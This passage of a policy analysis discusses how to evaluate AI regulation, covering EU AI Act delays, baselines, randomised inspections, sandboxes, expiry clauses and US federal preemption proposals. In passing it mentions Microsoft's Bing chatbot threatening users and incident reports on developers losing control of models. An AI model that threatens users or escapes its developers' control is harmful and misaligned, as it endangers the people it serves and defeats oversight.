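Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show how long a first choice can last. Its designers wrote the basic protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's program, reached 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day, but the weaknesses it exposed were still there when the network became commercial. The case only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma, because some of the knowledge came early. Computer scientists were writing about the security problem by 1976, but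 policymakers did not act on it.

### The rules that did change

AI rules have so far been fairly easy to change. The EU took only about nine months to turn the Omnibus from a proposal into law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Colorado replaced its first AI law less than seven weeks before that law was due to take effect. But both governments acted before anyone had to comply, when rules should be easy to change even if they become hard to change later.

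Rules already in force are a better test, and the Omnibus weakened one of them. Since February 2025, companies that supply or use AI had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they only have to support their staff's learning. But little made this duty hard to change, since it had no technical standard or dedicated agency behind it. The GDPR is a stronger test because companies have spent eight years complying with it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) points out that the Commission has reopened that law as well. If the GDPR changes substantially, large compliance costs are less of an obstacle to change than the theory suggests.

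None of these changes followed from a finding about harm. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards and late national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry. The reversals show that lobbying and missed deadlines can change AI rules. No good evaluation has been available, so it is not yet known whether one could also change them.

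One benefit of the delay is that researchers have sixteen more months, until 2 December 2027, to record how stand-alone high-risk systems perform without the rules.

### The reviews already in the law

The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives the dates by which the Commission must evaluate the AI Act. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but did not change these dates, so the reviews will have much less experience to draw on. The figures in brackets show the original plan.

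| Review due | Main subject | Months of stand-alone high-risk rules | Months of rules for AI in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | Supervision, transparency duties, possible new high-risk areas | 8 (24) | 0 (12) |
| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act | 20 (36) | 12 (24) |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement | 44 (60) | 36 (48) |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because high-risk systems on the market before the start date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by August 2030. If companies redesign a fifth of their systems each year, the rules will cover only about a third of the older ones by the August 2029 review. A duty that cut errors by 9 points in every system it covered would then lower average errors across the older systems by only 3 points. An evaluator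 should therefore record which systems the rules cover and report their results separately.

In its 2028 review, the Commission must pay special attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they impose, the standards, and the number of companies that enter the market. That list does not include companies that leave, injuries, or unfair rejections. The Commission may still study these, but only if somebody has collected the data.

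The Commission must also review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. It missed the first deadline, in August 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, published in May 2026, describes how officials asked member states for their views in May and June 2025. The bans had then applied for about four months, without enforcement, and the governments replied that there was little concrete data to justify a change. The review identified a possible gap for systems that produce sexual deepfakes, and the Omnibus then banned them. But Bertuzzi reports that legislators were already pushing for such a ban in March, so the published review cannot have started the change.

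More reviews will help only if governments create better evidence for them. The EU AI Act as first adopted gave member states 88 tasks, eight of which concern evaluation, according to a tally on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### What to record before a rule starts

Researchers need **baselines** to measure any change. The most urgent are those that nobody can reconstruct later, such as the results of sending matched fictitious applications to employers. Researchers would need to collect these in Colorado by 31 December 2026, the day before its law takes effect. For the EU's hiring rules, they have until December 2027, though earlier is better because companies will start preparing before then.

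Several baseline measurements are better than one. Suppose a figure swings by about 2 points from quarter to quarter in both the regulated place and its comparison, and a researcher measures it k times before the rule and once after. If the swings are independent, the standard error of the difference-in-differences estimate is

√[2 × 2² × (1 + 1/k)]

This gives 4.0 points with one baseline measurement and 3.2 with four. Repeated measurements are also needed to see how large the usual swings are.

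**Shared incident definitions** let researchers compare counts from different regimes. Without them, a higher count in the EU than in California may only mean that the EU counts more kinds of event. Regulators are unlikely to agree on one legal definition soon. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance for serious incidents in September 2025 and had not published the final version by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A common reporting form would be easier to agree on, and could record whether anyone was hurt, whether the developer lost control of a model and for how long, and how the event came to light. Analysts could then apply every regime's definition to the same events. It would not reveal incidents that companies fail to report.

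**Published analysis plans** guard against cherry-picking by fixing the outcome, comparison group and statistical test before the results exist. AI policy needs such plans more than most fields because many researchers will study the same few laws. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for about 1,000 companies, roughly every third one on a list. This design was convenient, so scholars reused it to study many unrelated outcomes. Davidson Heath and colleagues (2023) concluded that many of their findings may be false positives. If researchers test twenty independent outcomes at the 5 percent level and there is no true effect, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64 percent. A shared register of plans would at least show how many outcomes people had tested.

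### Staggered starts

A government that plans to regulate all companies can begin with some and use the others as a comparison. Suppose retailers must test their hiring software for bias from January and transport companies from July. By June, the share of companies that test has risen from 20 to 35 percent among retailers and from 20 to 24 percent among transport companies. The estimated effect of the rule is 15 − 4 = 11 percentage points. This estimate covers only the first six months, because the rule applies to both groups from July. It is also too low if some transport companies began testing early to prepare for the July deadline.

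The EU's staggered start dates for its high-risk rules offer a poor comparison. The rules cover stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, eight months before AI in products such as lifts and toys, and the two groups have little in common. The Omnibus may have accidentally created a closer match. According to the law firm Reed Smith, AI in machinery has left the Act's high-risk regime, while AI in lifts and medical devices remains in it. A researcher could compare control software in lifts with similar software in industrial machines, at least until the EU writes equivalent duties into its machinery rules.

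Introducing rules by company size has the same weakness, except among companies close to the size limit. The Omnibus extends simpler technical documentation to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. Comparing companies just above and just below those limits would show how much the simpler documentation saves and whether it leads to worse systems. It would not show the effect of the Act itself, because the Act applies to both groups.

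The cleanest method is to assign start dates at random. If the last digit of a company's tax number decided whether the rules applied to it from January or from July, the two groups would differ only by chance.

### Inspections in random order

Few agencies can inspect everybody at once, so somebody has to choose who comes first. New York City could make that choice by lot under its hiring law. (Its reviewers had looked only at employers that had already published an audit.) Suppose the city lists 200 employers that the law covers and draws 100 to inspect this year, leaving the rest for next year. At the end of this year, researchers check all 200 in the same way and find that 35 percent of the inspected employers comply, compared with 20 percent of the others. The standard error of the gap is

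√(0.35 × 0.65 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.062

The 15-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 27 points.

This result measures only what inspections add, not the effect of the whole regime, because the law binds all 200 employers. Perhaps 18 percent would have published audits and notices without any law, or perhaps none would. The lottery data cannot show which is true because they include no employer outside the law. Compliance is also only an early step toward less discrimination.

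If employers talk to one another, the threat of an inspection may also lead the second group to comply, which narrows the gap. An agency can measure this effect by inspecting 20 percent of employers in some industries and 80 percent in others, again by lot, and comparing compliance among the employers it did not inspect. If more of them comply in the industries with more inspections, the threat is increasing compliance.

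A random sample also gives the city an unbiased estimate of how many employers break the law, which its complaint hotline can't provide. If inspectors drew the sample from all large employers and could demand records, they could also estimate how many employers the law covers. The study that found 18 audits among 391 employers lacked that number.

California's safety agency has already picked workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

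The drawback of this method is that inspectors who follow a lottery spend less time on the worst suspects. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018) arranged extra inspections for a random half of about 960 factories. Pollution hardly fell. The regulator had been better at finding extreme polluters when it chose the factories itself, and the extra visits mostly went to factories with smaller violations. An AI regulator could therefore follow up serious complaints first and use a lottery for the remaining visits.

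Another experiment in Gujarat by Duflo and colleagues (2013) is relevant to Illinois's audits. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. New York City could test the same reform on its bias audits. Illinois has too few frontier developers for a precise experiment. If four of eight developers were assigned auditors, the lowest possible one-sided p-value would be 1/70, and only a very large effect would reach it.

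### Should governments randomise the law itself?

Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, propose testing legal rules with randomised trials, as researchers test medicines. They argue that theories about a policy often conflict and that historical data contain too few policy changes to settle the matter. They accept that randomisation will not suit every policy, but propose that once governments have more experience with it, agencies should normally have to publish a "randomization impact statement" to justify a new policy.

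The short-selling pilot shows that a regulator can apply two rules to similar companies and use the results. The Commission abolished the restriction on short selling for all companies in 2007, though it brought back a weaker version in 2010, after the financial crisis.

The main ethical objection to assigning rules at random is that it is unfair to give some people a protection that others lack. This objection is weaker when an agency cannot protect everyone at once anyway, as with inspections, and stronger when a legislature withholds a rule that it already believes will save lives. Randomly exempting some frontier model developers from safety testing would also be hard in practice, because a government would have to wait decades for enough catastrophes to compare the exempt developers with the rest, and a single catastrophe could hurt people everywhere.

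### Lotteries for sandbox places

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a product under a regulator's supervision, often with guidance or lighter rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, 2020) estimated that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it, and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any.

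Selection makes it hard to isolate the sandbox's effect on funding. The authority accepted 50 of the 146 applications for its first two rounds, looking for real innovation, benefits to consumers and readiness to test, qualities that also attract investors. Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing companies already in the sandbox with those that entered in later rounds, which had passed the same selection. But companies apply when they are ready to test a product, and they may look for money then with or without a sandbox. The study measured funding, so its results don't show whether customers were better or worse off.

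When more companies qualify for a sandbox than it can take, choosing among them by lottery removes the selection problem. Suppose 60 companies qualify for 20 places, and within two years 50 percent of the winners raise capital, compared with 30 percent of the losers. The 20-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points, so one round is weak evidence. Pooling the results of four countries that each ran such a lottery, with the same rules and outcome measures, would halve the standard error. If the gap stayed at 20 points, it would then be about 3 standard errors.

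The lottery measures the effect of admission on qualified companies that applied. It doesn't measure effects on companies that never applied, and it may miss part of a sandbox's usual effect. If investors treat admission as a sign that the regulator thinks highly of a company, admission by lottery gives them less reason to invest.

AI sandboxes will soon offer opportunities to try this. Every EU member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. The AI Office may also open one for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. Spain picked twelve high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025. Texas's 2025 AI law, as adopted, allows tests of up to 36 months and requires participants to report every quarter on performance and risks. Those reports provide some evaluation, but they can't show what the sandbox changed without comparable companies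 outside it.

### Access to company records

Process tracing depends on internal records, such as minutes of launch meetings, but companies have reasons not to create them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a paper on how rules can produce evidence, quotes legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help an opponent in court. It also notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. An evaluator who waits for voluntary disclosure will see a selection of records that favors the companies.

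The Omnibus partly solves this. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order companies to give it access, keep relevant documents and explain how their systems work. It can also appoint outside experts. Orders to keep documents are particularly useful now, because they preserve records that nobody has time to study yet. But officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the Act, and the law gives independent researchers no general right to see it. Governments could let vetted researchers work with the records in a secure room and publish only totals, as statistical agencies already do with tax data.

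### Expiry clauses

A review clause requires someone to write a report, while an expiry clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it. The main purpose of an expiry clause is to set a date on which keeping the rule takes as much effort as dropping it. Expiry alone doesn't show what effect the rule had, but if the rule lapses in one place and continues in another, researchers get a second comparison.

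A law's review or expiry date needs to fall after evidence of its effects is available. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years, but people could keep and sell those they already had. When Christopher Koper (2004) evaluated the ban shortly before it expired, he thought it was too early for a firm verdict on its effect on gun crime because so many old magazines were still in circulation. Congress let the ban lapse anyway. The AI Act's exemption for existing systems could likewise make its 2029 review too early for a firm verdict.

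Legislators can also make a law depend on the results of a trial, which Abramowicz and colleagues argue could help opposing parties agree. If one side thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a rule works and the other thinks there is a 20 percent chance, each expects the trial to prove it right, so both may vote for the law. The losing side could still change the law later, but it would have to explain why it no longer trusts a trial it had accepted.

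What happens to a rule when the evidence is inconclusive matters as much as the test itself. Suppose a rule expires unless a study finds a significant benefit. If inspections really raise compliance by 15 points, the 200-employer experiment would miss the effect about a third of the time, and the city would abandon inspections that work. Ending a rule only when a study rules out a worthwhile benefit would more often leave useless rules in place. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so an expiry test based on harm would always be inconclusive for rules meant to prevent them. Legislators would have to use an earlier measure, such as whether audits find serious faults that developers then fix.

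### How much evidence should come before a rule?

All of these measures assume that a rule exists or is coming. Some people think legislators should wait for better evidence before they pass one. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks behind them should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues reply that without rules the evidence may never arrive. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for decades while they played down what was already known. The available evidence is also skewed towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure, and a short record of success is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, a record that is compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent per flight.

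Their solution rests on a distinction. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules limit how they go about it, as nutrition labels do. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose fifteen goals:

| Type | Goals |
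|---|---|
| Institutions | Public AI institutes; a register of frontier models |
| Documents that developers must produce | Intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
| Use of those documents | Publication, with redactions; courts' power to compare a developer's documents with its peers' |
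| Other sources of information | Labels on AI-generated content; whistleblower protection; incident reports |

A February 2025 assessment rated the EU as fully meeting nine of the goals and partly meeting five, and the United Kingdom and the United States as fully meeting one each. The state frontier laws have since filled some of the gaps in the United States.

The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. In their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues also recommend disclosure, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, partly because these would produce evidence for later policy. They do not insist on waiting for observed harm either, and note that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. The two camps still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts what developers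 may build or release.

The case for process rules is good but slightly overstates what they deliver. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration duty practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. New York City's hiring law is a process rule in their sense, but it produced little evidence because its enforcement was weak and its scope was vague. A process rule may also become entrenched. Casper and colleagues answer the worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones by saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, but auditors and agencies with budgets to protect could also persuade them.

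How much evidence a restriction needs depends partly on how easily a government can undo it. Suppose a restriction costs $100 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm a year if a suspected risk is real. The government can act now, or wait two years until it knows. If the risk is real, acting now saves 2 × ($1 billion − $100 million) = $1.8 billion. If the risk is not real and the government can repeal the restriction after two years, the mistake costs $200 million. With p as the probability that the risk is real, acting now is worthwhile when

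p × 1.8 > (1 − p) × 0.2, or p > 0.10

If the restriction would stay in place for ten years regardless of the evidence, the mistake would cost $1 billion, and p would have to exceed 0.36. Lock-in therefore more than triples the probability that the government should require before it acts, and a credible expiry clause brings it back down.

But the technology may lock in too. If companies and customers will depend on it too heavily after two years for any restriction to be possible for the rest of the decade, waiting gives up ten years of the restriction's benefits, worth $9 billion, instead of two years. The threshold is then 0.10 again, even for a restriction that nobody can repeal.

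## Is it worth keeping rules different in order to learn?

Governments that cannot wait for evidence can instead act immediately with different rules and compare the results. The United States has ended up with different rules without planning to, because Congress has passed no general AI law and the states have legislated instead. Several proposals in Congress would replace some of those state laws with a single federal one. This preemption would spare companies the cost of following several sets of rules, but it would remove differences that researchers could learn from.

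### States as laboratories

The usual argument for variation goes back to 1932, when the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states could then copy the policies that worked.

Mallinson and colleagues apply this argument to AI. By 2023, they found, eighteen states had authorised tests of self-driving vehicles on public roads, but only five had laws on the privacy of the data that vehicles collect. They suggest using such differences to study how licensing and liability rules affect the spread of self-driving cars, what a state ban on TikTok does to people's use of social media, and whether openness about algorithms increases public trust. (Montana passed the first statewide TikTok ban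 in 2023, but a federal judge blocked it before it took effect.)

State rules for frontier models don't meet Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country. An Oklahoma ice company sold its ice locally, but a frontier model is usually the same in every state, so other states share the benefits and the mistakes of California's rules.

### The case for a single rule

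Separate rules cost companies money even when each rule is sensible. A company has to learn what every state requires before it starts selling, and then comply in each one. Mallinson and colleagues cite research finding that less variation in regulation leads to more entrepreneurs.

Much of this cost is the same for a company of any size. Suppose it takes $30,000 of legal work to check a product against one state's law. Checking it against ten different laws would cost $300,000, which is a much bigger expense for a startup than for Google. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes this argument on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech", and wants Congress to set the rules for AI models. It has a financial interest because it invests in AI startups whose costs the state laws could raise. It is also a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a national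 AI law in place of state ones.

The argument about small companies is weak for the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall only on large developers. It is stronger for Colorado's law on automated decisions, which has no small-business exemption. Unfortunately, laws like Colorado's are also the ones that comparisons between states can evaluate best.

Critics of state regulation also object that a large state can set national policy. About one in nine Americans lives in California. If companies follow its rules everywhere because they can't afford to leave its market, people in Wyoming live under a law they had no vote on.

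### Why states may run too few experiments, or the wrong ones

Susan Rose-Ackerman, in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), doubted that a federal system encourages politicians to innovate. A governor who tries a new policy takes the blame if it fails. If it works, governors elsewhere can copy it without taking the risk, so every governor has a reason to let someone else go first.

Suppose that testing a rule costs a state $30 million and there is an even chance that it works. If it does, it is worth $40 million to every state that adopts it. The first state can expect

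0.5 × 40 − 30 = −$10 million

so it does nothing. But if all fifty states would adopt a successful rule, the country as a whole can expect

0.5 × 50 × 40 − 30 = $970 million

Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), add that states may test the wrong policies. If one state leans towards full audits of hiring software and another towards a simple notice to applicants, a short audit would suit both fairly well, and a test of it in either state would inform both. But each state knows that if it tests the short audit, the other will wait and copy it. If the first state tests a full audit instead, its results are less useful to the second, which then has to run its own test. Both states experiment, but they learn less from each other than they could.

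Callander and Harstad's remedy is for the central government to impose a single policy only after the states have experimented. Each state then has a reason to try something the others could accept, because its policy might become the national one.

The frontier laws only partly fit these theories. New York did copy California, but before SB 53 had taken effect and anyone could see whether it worked. The texts also became more alike, whereas in Callander and Harstad's model states' policies diverge. Copying an untested law saves a state drafting time and reduces its political risk, but the country learns very little from it.

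### How much learning is worth

Suppose two rules are worth 100 and 60 a year to the country, in units that count both harm prevented and costs, and nobody knows which is which. If Congress picks one at random and keeps it for ten years, the expected value is

10 × (100 + 60) / 2 = 800

Alternatively, half the country tries each rule for two years. Having two rules costs companies an extra 5 a year, so each of these years is worth 80 − 5 = 75. Congress then compares the results and imposes the rule that looks better for the remaining eight years. If q is the probability that it chooses correctly, the expected value is

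2 × 75 + 8 × [100q + 60(1 − q)] = 630 + 320q

| Probability of choosing the better rule | Value over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 886 |
| 0.6 | 822 |
| 0.53 | 800, the same as one rule at once |
| 0.5 (nothing learned) | 790 |
| 0.3 (misleading evidence) | 726 |

So variation is worthwhile if q is above about 0.53, which is a low bar. Suppose an unbiased study estimates the true yearly difference of 40 between the rules, with normally distributed errors. With a standard error of 48, the estimate favors the better rule 80 percent of the time. With a standard error of 500, more than twelve times the true difference, it still does so 53 percent of the time. Even evidence this noisy is roughly enough to justify the variation, because the alternative is a coin toss and the total loss from two years of variation is only 10.

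Bias is a bigger danger than noise. If spillovers make the better rule look worse, q may fall below 0.5, and the country would have done better to choose at random.

The result depends most on the assumption that **the losing rule will disappear**. Suppose q is 0.8, but there is only a probability d that Congress or the states act on the result. Otherwise both rules stay in force, at 75 a year. The expected value is then

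150 + 8 × [92d + 75(1 − d)] = 750 + 136d

This exceeds 800 only if d is above about 0.37. If nobody ever acts on the evidence, ten years of variation are worth 750, which is less than picking a rule at random.

We have little reason to be confident that d is that high. The EU and Colorado both changed their AI rules before anyone had measured the effects. Mallinson and colleagues caution that state experiments spread slowly and incompletely, and that even a successful one may never become national policy. States also now mostly copy states controlled by the same party, so a good result in California may not persuade Texas.

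The calculation also assumes that the same rule is best everywhere. If half the states would do better under one rule and half under the other, permanent variation would be worth up to 950, even after subtracting the cost of having two rules. Another assumption is that Congress would learn nothing under a single rule. If studying one national rule for two years gave Congress a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly afterwards, a single rule would be worth 832 instead of 800, and the advantage of variation would shrink from 86 to 54. Finally, the calculation treats any mistake in the first two years as temporary, which would be wrong if the worse rule allowed a catastrophe.

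### Where the American dispute stands

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order asked for a proposed federal law that would preempt state laws that conflict with his administration's AI policy. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has also relied on lawsuits and the threat to withhold federal money.

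In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), but would leave alone state laws on how people use AI. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that the draft would turn the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. The draft would also override California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data.

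Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three members of each party behind it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption too broad, but it endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to it, or incident reports. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The July bill would therefore block fewer state laws than the June draft, but for longer, because its preemption clause has no expiry date.

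The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws that states have already passed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets, but a court might read the text differently.

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. They had not published the text.

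A third group in the House takes the opposite view on preemption. On 19 November the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger protections. The three have yet to publish the text of the bill.

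| Proposal | Stage reached | State laws it would block | Differences that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Removed by the Senate | Most AI laws, for ten years | Very few |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Laws on developing models, for three years | Laws on using AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Introduced in the House | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Laws on using AI, and probably whistleblower rules |
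| Senate draft, September 2026 | Under negotiation | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Outline | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Stricter state rules |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

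### What each proposal would do to the evidence

The 2025 moratorium would have done the most damage to learning. It covered automated decisions as well as AI models, so it would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its hiring rules and removed the kind of local differences that border comparisons need.

The two Obernolte and Trahan proposals separate the development of models from their use. This happens to roughly match the division between rules that researchers can't evaluate by comparing states and rules that they can. Under the FRONTIER Act, researchers could still compare Colorado with Wyoming on hiring, or Nebraska with its neighbours on health insurance. They could no longer compare the three state frontier laws, but the differences between those laws provide little evidence anyway.

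In return, they might get better data. The FRONTIER Act counts stolen model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, so it would capture many near misses that SB 53 does not. A single national count would also avoid counting the same incident in several states. The largest developers and their assessors would have to keep unredacted assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, which would help with process tracing if researchers ever gained access.

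Under a national rule, researchers would still have no unregulated American group for comparison, so they would have to rely on trends within companies or on countries with other rules. The bill sets heavier duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But, as with SB 53's thresholds, too few companies are near these cutoffs for a useful comparison.

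States also invent rules, even where they can't test them properly. Illinois added yearly audits to California's template, and the FRONTIER Act would now require audits nationwide, before Illinois has carried out any. With states barred from imposing duties in these areas, the next such idea would have to start in Congress. Mallinson and colleagues warn that federal action can crowd out useful state innovation.

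Differences in whistleblower protection between states might survive by accident. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas the bill closes to states, so California and Illinois could probably keep theirs, while New York's frontier law has none. If audits and reporting were the same everywhere, a researcher could compare how often staff in one company's Californian and New York offices raise safety concerns. At present, other differences among the three states' laws would confound that comparison.

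Preemption could also create a natural experiment. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit, but its clause blocking state laws has no such delay. If that clause covers SB 53, companies could spend up to a year with neither a state nor a federal duty to follow a framework. If a company dropped tests during that time, that would be good evidence that SB 53 had been making it run them. A lack of change would be harder to interpret, because the company would know that the federal duty was coming.

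The SAFE AI Act would allow only stricter state rules, so researchers could study what added requirements achieve, but not what happens when a state requires less. Spillovers between states would still hide the benefits of a stricter rule for frontier models, such as Illinois's audit requirement.

The June draft's three-year limit is useful because Congress would have to decide again, and Trahan's office presents this as one of its purposes. But the draft would make the states follow one rule first and let them experiment only afterwards, which is the reverse of the order Callander and Harstad recommend. To follow their advice, Congress could leave the Illinois law in force until the first audits have taken place in 2028, and announce now that it will choose a national rule after that. Even without comparing states, it could learn from those audits by checking whether the auditors found serious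 faults and whether the developers fixed them.
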